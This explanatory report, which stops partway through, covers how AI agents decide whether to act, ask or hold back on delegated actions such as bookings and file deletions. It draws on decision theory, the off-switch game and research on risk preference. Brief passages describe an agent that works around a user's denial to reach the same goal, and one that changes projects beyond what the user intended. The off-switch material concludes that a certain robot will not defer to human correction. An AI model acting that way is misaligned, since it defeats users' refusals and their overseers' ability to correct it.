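# Learning an Individual User's Risk Tolerance for Delegated Actions Without Costly Errors

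## What an agent must know about a user before it acts unasked

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that does tasks by operating other software such as a mailbox, a web browser or a payment service. Much of its work, such as reading a page or comparing prices, changes nothing. When it sends, buys, deletes or shares something on a user's behalf, it takes a delegated action, and someone bears the consequences. Before each delegated action, the agent can go ahead, ask the user first, or hold back. The right choice depends on the user as well as the action.

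Suppose Ingrid and Paul each tell the same assistant, "Get me to Lisbon for the conference on the 14th, and keep it cheap." The assistant finds a nonrefundable seat for $300 and a refundable one on the same plane for $450. It buys the $300 seat without asking. Ingrid is glad to find the confirmation in her inbox, and a question would have annoyed her. Paul is angry because he wanted to see the fare before any money left his account, and he might have chosen the refundable seat. Since they made the same request, the assistant could not have learned from the request alone which of them wanted to be asked first.

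A product with one rule for everybody will get one of them wrong. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, note that many recent proposals do apply a single security policy to all users of a product, and they argue that people's differing needs call for policies at the level of the user. (Sellers have rules of their own. United Airlines announced in November 2026 that it would not let AI agents make reservations for travellers at all, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, so the example needs a more welcoming airline.)

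### Acting, asking and holding back

The choice between acting, asking and doing nothing is older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft Outlook. It used the text of an email to estimate the probability that the reader wanted to make an appointment. Depending on that estimate and on the benefits and drawbacks of stepping in, LookOut did nothing, asked the reader, or opened the calendar and filled in the details. Users could set the two cut-off points between these responses.

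*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for present-day agents, using the term "delegation envelope" for the set of actions the agent has authority to take. The agent acts when an action is inside the envelope, asks when it is at the edge, and abstains or escalates when it is outside. When the agent can only estimate whether an action is inside, it needs at least as much certainty for a more severe action as for a less severe one.

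Deference is the extent to which an agent leaves decisions to its user. It comes in degrees, partly because an agent can do some of a task and leave the rest to the user. An assistant unsure about Paul could compare the fares, fill in his passport details and stop at the payment page. Horvitz recommended this kind of restraint, in which an uncertain agent does less but does it correctly.

### What a "yes" can mean

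Suppose the assistant had shown Ingrid an approval prompt, a request to allow or deny one proposed action, and she had clicked "allow". Her click would partly reflect how she feels about risk, but it would also reflect three other things.

One thing the agent must know is what Ingrid wants. She may care about price and have no use for flexibility. A traveller who hopes to arrive a day early would turn down the same fare for reasons unrelated to risk.

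Her risk tolerance is how much chance of an unwanted outcome she accepts in return for a benefit or for not being interrupted. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, separate it from wants by means of two diners. Nate and Kate both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Both think they have about a 50% chance of a table at the fashionable place, which takes no reservations, while the mediocre one is certain. Nate takes his chances and Kate does not. If a failed attempt counts as zero, the gamble is worth slightly more on average, so an assistant that knew Kate's ranking and the odds, and went by the average, would still choose wrongly for her. One could reply that Kate just values reliability more than Nate does, which would make risk tolerance one more want. The assistant's problem stays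 the same under either description, because a ranking of restaurants does not contain the missing information. (Whether an agent ought to copy its user's attitude to risk is a further, ethical question.)

Ingrid's click also reflects how competent she thinks the assistant is. She may assume it has checked the connection and the baggage rules. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners about permission requests from coding agents, and 57% were more likely to grant a request when they trusted the tool or its vendor because of experience or reputation. Such a user can refuse an action from a new agent and approve the same action from a familiar one because she thinks an error is less likely, even though her risk tolerance hasn't changed.

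The agent must also know whether the user has authorised it to take this step. People can be satisfied with the work and still object that nobody asked them. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 students use an agent that wrote and sent an email to a professor. Most rated the email adequate or good, but all 20 identified the missing confirmation step as the riskiest part of the task. The researchers call this "delegation regret". One student had told the agent to send the email but still expected it to stop for a review.

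Even when people act in good faith, it can be unclear what they have authorised, because an instruction leaves most of its conditions unstated. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, describes an agent that books a connecting flight that meets every specification but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The passenger could dispute the payment as unauthorised, arguing that a usable ticket was an implicit condition. Software permissions can also allow more than the user intends. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it also changed others, which its permissions allowed but the practitioner had not intended.

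Legal authority also does not settle what the user meant. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), points to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 of the 50 US states have adopted. Under this law, an "electronic agent" can probably bind its user to a purchase that no human reviewed, although the user may be able to undo the purchase if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct an error. Paul might therefore owe the $300 for a ticket he never felt he had agreed to buy.

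The distinctions matter because the parts of a "yes" carry over to new cases differently. A taste for cheap flights is weak evidence of what someone wants in a hotel. Confidence in the assistant's fare searches may not extend to its emails. Risk tolerance might carry over more widely, but that needs to be tested, and authorisation may cover only the one ticket. An assistant that attributes Ingrid's click entirely to risk tolerance may then book her a non-refundable hotel that she would have refused.

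Some clicks reveal hardly anything about a user's preferences. Salerno and colleagues heard from practitioners who approved familiar prompts without much thought, or because a deadline was close. People also pay less attention as they answer more prompts, which is called approval fatigue, and the researchers warn against reading repeated approvals as stable preferences. Denials are ambiguous too. If Paul clicks "deny" on a fare purchase, he may be ruling out that fare, every non-refundable fare, or any payment he has not seen. An agent that assumes the narrowest meaning will look for another way to reach the same goal. That is often helpful, but sometimes it is what the user was trying to stop.

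### Asking for permission and asking for a fact

A second reason for an agent to ask is that it may have misunderstood the request, which has little to do with the user's risk tolerance. *AI Concierge Services* (2026), a note on booking agents by the law firm Morgan Lewis, opens with a traveller who asks for a quiet oceanfront hotel in Naples. The agent books a non-refundable room in Naples, Florida, but the traveller's flight to Rome suggests they meant Naples, Italy.

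Here the assistant did not know which Naples the traveller meant, and it needed to ask. The traveller had already requested a booking, so broader permission would have changed nothing. Even an approval prompt might have failed, because someone with Italy in mind could easily say yes to "Book the oceanfront hotel in Naples?"

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of test scenarios for agents, treats requesting a missing fact and asking for permission as separate responses, alongside acting and refusing. "Which of the two files called final_report.pdf do you mean?" requests a fact. "May I permanently delete this file?" requests permission, and it can be the right question even when the agent knows everything about the file. A "yes" would settle the question about deletion but wouldn't tell the agent which of the two files the user meant.

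Permission tells an agent more about a user's risk tolerance than facts do. A traveller who gives "Italy" as the destination reveals nothing about how much risk they accept, because even the most easygoing user would have to supply it. The agent also needs to establish the facts before it asks for permission. If its prompt leaves out the one-hour connection or the word "Florida", the user approves a different action from the one the agent will take, so the approval is poor evidence of their risk tolerance. In practice, an agent often requests a fact and permission in the same question. If it asks "Shall I take the early flight or the refundable one?", the reply "the early one" may or may not include permission to pay.

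### False allows and needless questions

An agent that chooses between acting and asking can make two kinds of error. A false allow is an action the agent takes without asking that the user would have refused, as with Paul's ticket. A needless question is a request for approval that the user would rather not have received, as a request to Ingrid would have been. An evaluation that counts only false allows would give a perfect score to an agent that asks about everything, so DelegationBench scores both kinds of error.

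A user who approves an action may still have wanted to be asked. Paul might have looked at the $300 fare, approved it, and been glad that the assistant checked. A log would show the same "allow" for him as for Ingrid, who was irritated by the question, so needless questions are hard to detect from logs.

A false allow can lose Paul $300, take hours of his time with customer service and make him unwilling to use the assistant again, while a needless question takes Ingrid a few seconds. This favours asking in any single case, but false allows are occasional and an agent can ask dozens of questions in an afternoon. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. Needless questions also weaken the protection that necessary ones provide, because a user who has stopped reading the prompts will approve bad actions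 along with good ones. These approvals will not appear in the log as false allows, since the agent did ask. Occasionally, waiting for an answer does more harm than acting, as when the fare sells out while Ingrid is asleep.

How sure an agent must be of a user's approval before it acts alone depends on how much harm an unwanted action would do compared with the bother of an unnecessary question. This ratio varies by user and by action.

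### Reversibility, size of loss and effect on other people

Three features of an action largely determine how much harm a false allow would do, and reversibility is the easiest to see. Pochampally gives the example instruction "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder." An agent could move a thumbnail image to the Trash, where the user can easily restore it for 30 days, or delete it permanently. The instruction fits both actions equally well, but the user may lose the file for good if the agent deletes it by mistake. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 69% were less willing to let an agent delete files. The kind of command is only a rough guide, though, because deleting a file that has a backup is less serious than changing a system setting that nobody can restore.

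The option to reverse an action also costs money and often has a deadline. The refundable seat to Lisbon costs $150 more. Paul would be paying for the right to change his mind, but Ingrid is certain to travel, so she would waste the $150.

The size of the possible loss matters separately from whether the action can be undone. A $4 bus ticket and a flight may both be non-refundable, but few people would want the agent to ask before buying the bus ticket. How large a loss is also depends partly on the user, since $300 can be trivial to one person and a month's savings to another.

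Effects on other people are harder to quantify. A sender can apologize for an email that has reached a professor but cannot take it back. In the study by Pochampally and colleagues, students wanted to be asked for approval much more for the email task, which the researchers rated as moderate in stakes, than for a high-stakes check of coursework files whose result they could verify themselves. The tasks differed in several ways, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of irreversibility from that of having an outside recipient, but it does suggest that high stakes alone are not enough to make people want a prompt. There is also a moral difference, because Paul can accept a risk to his own money but not one on behalf of the people in his address book.

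These features narrow the question but don't settle it. Three people labelled the scenarios in DelegationBench from the same descriptions, and of the 149 cases with a majority answer, 70 had one dissenter. The labellers were judging for an imagined user, and some of the disagreement may come from reading the scenarios differently.

### Why a user's limit is hard to learn

If an action's features do not determine whether the agent should take it unasked, the agent has to learn about the user. *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* (Ou, 2026) treats risk tolerance as a hidden function of the action and its context, which the agent can observe only through the user's approvals and denials. The agent uses these to estimate the probability that the user would approve each new action. It acts when the estimate is high, holds back when it is low, and asks when it falls in between (the ask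 band).

An agent learns the most from cases where acting without asking is dangerous. Suppose the agent puts the chance that Paul would approve an action at 99%. He will almost certainly say "yes" if asked, so his answer provides only about 0.08 bits of information on average. At 50%, his answer provides a full bit, some twelve times as much, but an agent that acts without asking will be wrong half the time. An agent that learns by acting and waiting for complaints would therefore make false allows, taking actions Paul would have refused, in the cases it learns the most from.

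Asking the user can teach the agent the same thing with less harm, provided that the user reads the prompt and has the patience for it, but asking is not enough on its own. In Ou's simulations, asking only inside the ask band taught the agent no more about the boundary than asking the same number of questions at random, partly because the agent never rechecked the actions it had become sure of. Such an agent can fail to notice when a user changes their mind.

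The difficulty is greatest during the cold start, when the agent has little or no data about a new user or a new kind of action. The agent has the most to learn in this period, but the user also has the least reason to forgive a mistake. Safe exploration means gathering information while keeping the resulting harm below a set limit. Caution alone does not achieve this. If an assistant buys Paul only refundable tickets and never asks about the others, he will not lose a fare, but the assistant will never find out that he would happily have let it buy a $40 nonrefundable train ticket.

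## How risk tolerance sets the point at which to act, ask or hold back

To compare an unwanted action with an unnecessary question, an agent needs numbers for both. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, B the benefit of a wanted action, L the loss from an unwanted one, and c the burden of a question, mostly in attention and delay. B, L and c must share the same units. Dollars work if L includes the annoyance and the hours on the phone as well as the money. Holding back has a value of zero.

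### Deriving the two thresholds

Suppose for now that the user reads every question and always answers correctly. On average, the three options are then worth:

- acting: pB − (1 − p)L
- asking: pB − c
- holding back: 0

A user who is asked approves the action if they want it and rejects it if they don't, so asking keeps the whole benefit and avoids the whole loss. Acting is better than asking only when the expected loss, (1 − p)L, is smaller than the burden of asking, c, so p must exceed 1 − c/L. Asking is better than holding back when the expected benefit, pB, is larger than c, so p must exceed c/B. The ask band is the range of p between these two thresholds.

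The benefit B does not appear in the upper threshold because the agent obtains that benefit whether it acts or asks. The action's usefulness therefore doesn't justify skipping a question, unless the delay itself would spoil the benefit.

Suppose the Lisbon ticket is worth 10 to both Ingrid and Paul if they want it, and the assistant is 99% sure that each does. Each loses 1 by being asked a question, while an unwanted ticket would mean a loss of 500 for Paul and 50 for Ingrid. For Paul, acting is worth 9.9 − 5 = 4.9 and asking is worth 8.9, so the assistant should ask. For Ingrid, acting is worth 9.4 and asking is worth 8.9, so it should buy the ticket. Paul's upper threshold is 99.8% and Ingrid's is 98%. The fraction c/L therefore measures risk tolerance, since Paul accepts up to a 0.2% chance of an unwanted purchase to avoid a question and Ingrid accepts up to 2%.

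*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993), which predates this derivation, described email and calendar assistants that used two thresholds. Each assistant memorised what its user did in each situation. When something new arrived, it looked up the most similar past cases and computed a confidence score, which was higher if those cases were close matches and the user had acted the same way in them. If the score passed a "tell-me" threshold, the assistant suggested an action, and if it also passed a higher "do-it" threshold, the assistant went ahead and the user could read a report later. Users set both thresholds for each kind of action, and could choose a higher "do-it" threshold for actions that were harder to reverse. But the score was not a probability of approval, so users could not work out the right setting from how much harm a mistake would do.

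Horvitz supplied that link in 1999 by giving a utility to each combination of what the system does and what the user wants. The expected value of each option is then a straight line in p, and the thresholds are where the lines cross. Horvitz also let the utility lost by asking depend on whether the user wanted the action, which is more realistic, since Paul may be grateful for a question that stops a bad purchase. If asking reduces utility by c only when the user wanted the action, the upper threshold becomes L/(L + c). For Ingrid that is 98.04% instead of 98%, so this refinement barely changes the threshold when L is much larger than c.

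The utilities also change with circumstances. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is absorbed in something else, which raises the threshold for acting, and that failing to help does more harm when the user is rushed, which lowers it. LookOut's users could enter their own utilities instead of choosing thresholds. Any threshold implies a judgment about how bad each outcome is. Someone who picks 98%, for example, is treating an unwanted action as 50 times as bad as a question.

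### When the ask band disappears

The ask band exists only if c/B is below 1 − c/L, or equivalently, if c is below BL/(B + L). That limit is 8.3 for Ingrid and 9.8 for Paul, so both have a wide ask band when c is 1.

Now suppose a bus ticket is worth 10 to Ingrid if she wants it and costs her 4 if she doesn't. The limit is now about 2.9. If she is in a meeting and a question would cost her 3, asking is not the best option at any value of p, even though a mistaken purchase would cost her more than the question. The agent should buy the ticket if p exceeds L/(B + L), or 29%, and hold back otherwise. The threshold is low because she has more to gain than to lose.

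*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses an agent that can search for missing information before it asks a human. The best policy is to ask after a certain number of searches have failed, and that number grows with the penalty for asking. In the worked example, the agent asks at once when the penalty is 1.5 or less, after one failed search when it is 3, after three when it is 8, and after six when it is 60. Searching first suits facts such as Paul's passport number. Searching his old emails might also raise the agent's estimate of p, but it won't give the agent his permission.

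The user can also correct some mistakes afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares asking first with acting and letting the user correct mistakes, and acting can be better when correction is easy. In the formula, L is the loss that remains after correction. If the airline lets Paul cancel for free within a day and he sees the confirmation in time, L might fall from 500 to 20, and his threshold from 99.8% to 95%.

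### What a question is worth

Both thresholds are special cases of the value of information, a more general idea from decision theory. A question is worth the average improvement in the agent's decision once it has the answer. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language-model agents. The agent estimates how likely each possible user intention is, simulates the answers to several candidate questions, and asks the most valuable one if its value exceeds the penalty for asking. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Those alternatives included agents that asked whenever their confidence fell below a fixed level, which the researchers had to retune for each task and each penalty. However, the researchers also set the value of success themselves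 (10 for a correct diagnosis, 1 for guessing an animal), whereas an agent working for Paul would first have to find out his L.

For a yes-or-no approval, the value of the user's answer is the smaller of the expected benefit, pB, and the expected loss, (1 − p)L. The answer avoids the expected loss if the agent would otherwise act, and gains the expected benefit if it would otherwise hold back. In Paul's case the two amounts are 9.9 and 5, so the answer is worth 5, and the burden of asking is 1.

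The same quantity is central to a result in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) about whether a machine would let people overrule it. The paper models a robot that can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability both to the action being good and to its being bad.

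Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put no penalty on waiting. With c at zero, the thresholds move to 0 and 1, and the agent asks about everything it isn't certain of. An assistant built that way would be safe for Paul, but Ingrid would find it unbearable. Once asking carries a penalty, the agent has a reason to defer only when its uncertainty is large enough, or the stakes high enough, to outweigh that penalty.

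### When the user misses mistakes

People sometimes approve actions without reading them. Let r be the probability that a user rejects an unwanted action when asked. Asking then prevents only part of the loss, so it is worth pB − (1 − p)(1 − r)L − c, and its advantage over acting shrinks to (1 − p)rL − c.

Suppose Paul catches only 13.6% of unwanted actions, the rate found in one trial. Asking him then saves an average of 0.01 × 0.136 × 500 = 0.68, which is less than the cost of asking, 1. The table gives the value of each option at p = 0.99 and c = 1.

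| User and action | B | L | r | Acting | Asking | Holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingrid, attentive | 10 | 50 | 1 | **9.40** | 8.90 | 0 |
| Paul, attentive | 10 | 500 | 1 | 4.90 | **8.90** | 0 |
| Paul, inattentive | 10 | 500 | 0.136 | **4.90** | 4.58 | 0 |
| Paul, inattentive, minor benefit | 2 | 500 | 0.136 | −3.02 | −3.34 | **0** |

Paul would have to catch at least 20% of unwanted actions for asking to be worthwhile at this level of confidence. His ask band, which ran from 10% to 99.8% when he was attentive, now runs only from about 98.0% to 98.5%. Below that band, the agent should hold back even from actions he probably wants, because it can't rely on him to stop the unwanted ones. If the benefit is only 2, the band disappears and the agent should hold back at 99% confidence.

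If r is fixed, the agent should act alone sooner because Paul has stopped paying attention, since the prompt was hardly protecting him. That seems perverse, but a clearer prompt might raise r above 20%, which would make asking the best option again.

In one experiment, r did seem to depend on how the agent asked. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action denied 142 of the 238 beyond-task actions they saw, or 60%. Another group first set a rule for each kind of action and mostly chose "ask". They received 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but denied only 66 of the 199 beyond-task actions they saw, or 33%. So people who get fewer prompts don't necessarily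 judge them more strictly. The comparison is loose, because the second group saw only the actions that their own rules sent back to them. These rates are also imperfect estimates of r, since participants could welcome an action outside the task. For example, 30 of the 34 people in the first group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that waiting can be worse than acting when the human makes mistakes. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. For a robot that is certain what the human wants, waiting is best only if the human never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that a robot with no uncertainty will not defer to a human of limited rationality.

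However, this model of human error fits approval fatigue poorly. It assumes that people make random mistakes, and make fewer of them as the stakes rise. Even the least reliable person in the model, who decides by coin flip, would stop half of all harmful actions, so random error alone can't produce a catch rate of 13.6%. Someone who has got used to clicking "allow" is biased towards yes, and an agent that accounts only for random mistakes would rely too much on the approval prompt.

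Users can also mistakenly refuse actions they want. *CAPTURE* (2026), on agents that remember their users' preferences, assumes that answers are wrong equally often in both directions and counts every wrong decision as a loss of 1. The expected loss of always asking is then the loss from asking a question plus the error rate of the answers. If each question adds a loss of 0.02 and 5% of answers are wrong, always asking reduces the expected loss only if the agent would be wrong more than 7% of the time without asking.

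### Why act-or-ask choices reveal only a ratio

An agent usually can't observe L or c. At best, it can observe when a user would rather be asked and when they would rather have the job done without being asked. Those choices depend only on the ratio c/L.

Suppose Ingrid has c = 1 and L = 50. Her colleague Tomas minds interruptions and unwanted purchases five times as much as she does, so he has c = 5 and L = 250. Both have an upper threshold of 98%. The agent will not learn from their act-or-ask choices, however many it records, that Tomas minds both much more than Ingrid does.

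The difference starts to matter if, for example, insurance caps the loss from any unwanted booking at 50. Ingrid's threshold then stays at 98%, but Tomas's falls to 90%. An agent that had treated them as the same kind of user would keep asking Tomas questions he no longer wants.

Inattention makes it harder to infer risk tolerance from how often a user wants to be asked. If the user catches only a fraction r of errors when prompted, the upper threshold, above which the agent acts without asking, is 1 − c/(rL), where c is the burden of a prompt and L is the harm from an error. A user who wants fewer prompts may therefore dislike interruptions (high c), tolerate errors (low L) or have noticed that they no longer read the prompts (low r).

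Choices between asking and holding back provide the missing information, because they depend on c/B. If the ticket is worth 10 to both travellers, the agent should start asking Ingrid at 10% and Tomas at 50%. Someone who knows B in dollars can then calculate c, and use c to calculate L. But the evidence is hard to collect, because users rarely learn of the actions an agent considered and dropped, and so rarely complain about them.

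Another approach is to weigh interruptions separately. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) defines λ as the amount of task reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of burden on their attention. Demanding or poorly justified questions count as more units than simple, necessary ones. On this view, c depends on the question as well as on Tomas, so an agent could lower it by asking better questions.

### Adding risk aversion

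Few people see a small chance of a large loss as equal to a large chance of a small one just because the averages match, although the discussion so far has treated them as equal. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1 with another that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both are worth 4.5 on average, but almost nobody would be indifferent between them.

A curved utility function can represent risk aversion by making each further dollar lost hurt more than the one before. A loss of $500 then counts more than ten times as much as a loss of $50. The agent uses this larger value for L in the same formula, and the rest of the derivation is unchanged.

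Curvature doesn't explain every attitude to risk, however. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities to these sums produces both preferences, so some theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

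A simple version starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by the square of its probability instead of the probability itself. Suppose the assistant is 98.5% sure that Ingrid wants the ticket. On plain averages, acting is worth 9.10 and asking 8.85, so it should buy. Squaring the probability gives about 0.97, which puts more weight on the worst outcome. Acting is then worth −50 + 0.97 × 60 = 8.2 and asking is worth −1 + 0.97 × 10 = 8.7, so the assistant should ask. Asking gives up a small, certain amount to avoid a large but unlikely loss.

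This weighting moves Ingrid's upper threshold from 98% to about 99%, as would doubling her L from 50 to 100. An agent therefore can't determine from her act-or-ask choices alone whether she gives extra weight to the worst case or stands to lose more.

### Thresholds that rise with severity

The upper threshold, 1 − c/L, rises with the possible loss, L. If c is 1, the threshold is 98% for a loss of 50, 99.8% for 500 and 99.98% for 5,000. The delegation envelopes in *Toward a Science of Intent* also require more certainty for more severe actions. That proposal is conceptual and doesn't specify how steeply the requirement should rise, whereas the expected-value rule determines this once c and L are known.

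The required certainty also covers more than the user's wishes. The agent must be sure enough that four conditions all hold: it has understood the task, relied on acceptable evidence, used a permitted method and had the authority to act. If each is 99% likely and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is only 96%, which would be too low for Ingrid's ticket. Severity here depends on the action, and an institution's policy sets the limits, whereas L depends on the person. In the example of a company travel agent, the agent may rebook by itself only if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200.

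For severe actions, the required certainty is soon higher than an agent could verify from one user's history. A 99.98% threshold allows one error in 5,000 actions, and Paul will never approve 5,000 large transfers. Estimating p from a user's data is hard even at lower thresholds. The agent will therefore have to ask about severe actions or break them into safer parts. *Toward a Science of Intent* suggests placing a hold on a fare without buying it. If the airline releases the hold for free, L is small, so the agent can place it without asking and then ask about the payment.

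The timing of the question matters too. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that handing a decision over is most useful before the agent commits itself, and may become less useful as side effects accumulate. Asking Paul about the hotel helps little if the assistant has already bought a flight he didn't want. A threshold that is right for a single decision can also be wrong for a series. If the assistant makes ten independent purchases for Ingrid, each with a 99% chance of being one she wants, each passes her threshold, but there is almost a 10% chance that she didn't want at least one.

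## Whether a person has one stable risk tolerance

If Ingrid weighs unwanted actions against interruptions in the same way for airfares, emails and files, and still does next year, the assistant can learn this once and use it everywhere. If she doesn't, it could apply what it learned from airfares and send emails she would have stopped. Psychologists and economists call this trait "risk preference" and have long disagreed about how consistent it is in each person. They have mostly studied things like lotteries, drinking and skydiving, so their results may not apply to software agents.

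### What people say and what they do in experiments

Most studies of risk preference use a single measure, which can't show whether another measure would have ranked the same people differently. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) used 39 measures to study 1,507 people aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. Twenty-two measures recorded stated preferences (what people say they want), for example whether they say they generally take risks. Eight recorded how often people did risky things such as smoking or gambling. The other nine came from tasks, mostly with real money at stake, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon. Many economists trust such tasks more than questionnaires because the tasks capture revealed preferences (what people's behaviour suggests they want).

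If all 39 measures captured the same trait, the same people would come out as risk-takers on most of them. The self-descriptions agreed somewhat with each other (average correlation 0.20) and less with reports of actual risky behaviour (0.13), but hardly at all with the tasks (0.06). The tasks hardly agreed with each other either (0.08). When the researchers averaged each person's rank across the tasks, the averages looked almost like those from randomly shuffled ranks.

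Frey and colleagues then fitted a model that divides the differences between people into a part common to all measures and parts shared by only some. They found a general factor, R. The whole model explained 31% of the variation, and R accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. Similar models of intelligence explain about 50%. R reflected self-descriptions and reported behaviour but explained little or none of the variation in how people acted in the tasks.

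In research on impulsivity, self-reports correlate at about 0.5 with the judgments of people who know the person, while tasks correlate with those judgments at about 0.1. Frey and colleagues cite this as evidence against the idea that self-descriptions agree only because people have a fixed and possibly mistaken image of themselves. They suggest that someone answering a general question draws on many remembered episodes, whereas a task captures one response to one unusual situation.

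The tasks may also disagree because people approach them differently. *The risk elicitation puzzle* (Pedroni and colleagues, 2017), a second paper on the Basel-Berlin Risk Study's participants, fitted models of the decision process to the tasks. According to the study team's website summary, people used quite different strategies from task to task, with little clear pattern, and even the fitted risk parameters agreed poorly. *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* (Holzmeister and Stefan, 2020) gave each participant four widely used tasks and also got considerably different estimates.

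This makes it harder for an agent to learn Paul's risk tolerance from his clicks. An approval prompt, like these tasks, presents a specific choice in a specific format, so his response may depend partly on the wording.

### Stability over months and years

Six months later, 109 of the participants in Basel and Berlin repeated all the measures. R was very stable, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two sessions. The correlations for the tasks averaged 0.46.

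*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled much more data, covering 358 measures and 579,114 respondents from 33 long-running surveys. It estimated each measure's reliability, which is the share of the differences between people that is not random error. The table compares its averages with those of the earlier study.

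| Type of measure | Agreement within type (Frey) | Agreement within type (Bagaïni) | Correlation after six months (Frey) | Reliability (Bagaïni) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Reported behaviour | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Tasks | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

*An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (2025) cites 0.5 as the lowest acceptable correlation between two measures of the same thing, and 0.8 as evidence that a measure is stable, usually with one or two weeks between tests. None of the averages in the table reaches these levels, but R passes 0.8 with a much longer gap between tests.

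Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.17 across all pairs of measures. Whether two measures concerned the same area of life explained 11% of the variation in how well they agreed, and whether they were of the same type explained 7.5%. The reliability of the measures explained less than 1%, so random error does not seem to be the main reason the average correlation is so low.

The reliability of reported behaviour also varied widely around the averages. It was 0.91 for smoking but 0.18 for ethical behaviour. Self-descriptions were most stable in middle age, and correlations fell as the gap between surveys grew.

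These correlations measure only whether people kept the same ranking. If everyone became more cautious by the same amount, the correlation would still be perfect, but all of an agent's thresholds would be out of date. So even with a correlation of 0.85, an agent can't assume that Ingrid's threshold will stay right once it is set.

### Money, health and social life

A person may take risks with money but avoid them in social situations. Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, developed a questionnaire to measure such differences. They started by asking 560 American undergraduates about 101 risky activities, such as co-signing a friend's car loan, bungee jumping and cheating on an exam. The activities came from five domains: financial, health and safety, recreational, ethical and social. Respondents were not consistently cautious or bold across the domains.

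Blais and Weber (2006), in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*, gave a shorter version of the scale to 359 English- and French-speaking adults. Risk-taking varied about seven times as much between domains within a person as it did between people. Some of the variation between domains is probably common to everyone, so the result is weaker evidence against a general risk tolerance than it appears. Most people, for example, are presumably more willing to disagree with an authority figure than to pass off someone else's work as their own. An agent can learn shared differences like this from its other users.

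For personalisation, it matters whether people who are bold in one domain also tend to be bold in another. *Towards a Typology of Risk Preference* (Frey, Duncan and Weber, 2020) examined this in 3,123 American adults who took the same questionnaire. The correlations between the questionnaire's five domains averaged 0.32 and ranged from 0.01 to 0.69. Knowing how someone handles risk in one domain therefore helps a little, on average, to predict how they handle it in another, and for some pairs of domains it doesn't help at all.

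Weber and colleagues explain how a person could have a single risk tolerance, in one sense, and still take more risks in some domains than in others. They model the appeal of a risky option as a weighted sum of its expected benefit and the risk the person perceives. The weight on perceived risk is the person's attitude, which could stay the same across domains even if the perceived risk varies. They cite research in which entrepreneurs differed from other managers in being too optimistic about risks rather than in liking risk more. In their own data, differences in risk-taking between domains and between men and women were associated more with differences in perceived risks and benefits than with differences in attitude.

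On this account, Paul may refuse to let the assistant delete a file because he thinks the deletion is permanent. If the assistant tells him the file will stay in the Trash for 30 days, he might agree without becoming more tolerant of risk. One weakness in the evidence is that the same respondents rated both how risky an activity was and how likely they were to do it, and people may play down the risks of things they already want to do.

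### What people delegate to AI agents

None of this research shows that a person who smokes or buys volatile shares will also let an agent send emails unsupervised. Three studies from 2026 examined delegation directly, and their results seem to conflict.

In *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues gave 73 undergraduates 16 tasks in a website-management program, such as editing a post or deleting a user. Twenty-five students could choose between the ordinary menus and a chat assistant. Another 25 had the same choice but were told to rely on the assistant as much as possible, and the remaining 23 had no assistant.

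The researchers expected students to use the assistant less for operations that could destroy data, but students exchanged an average of 0.39 messages with it per deletion task and 0.25 per update task. The differences between types of operation were not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Differences between students mattered far more, accounting for about half the variance in use, and some students hardly used the assistant even when told to.

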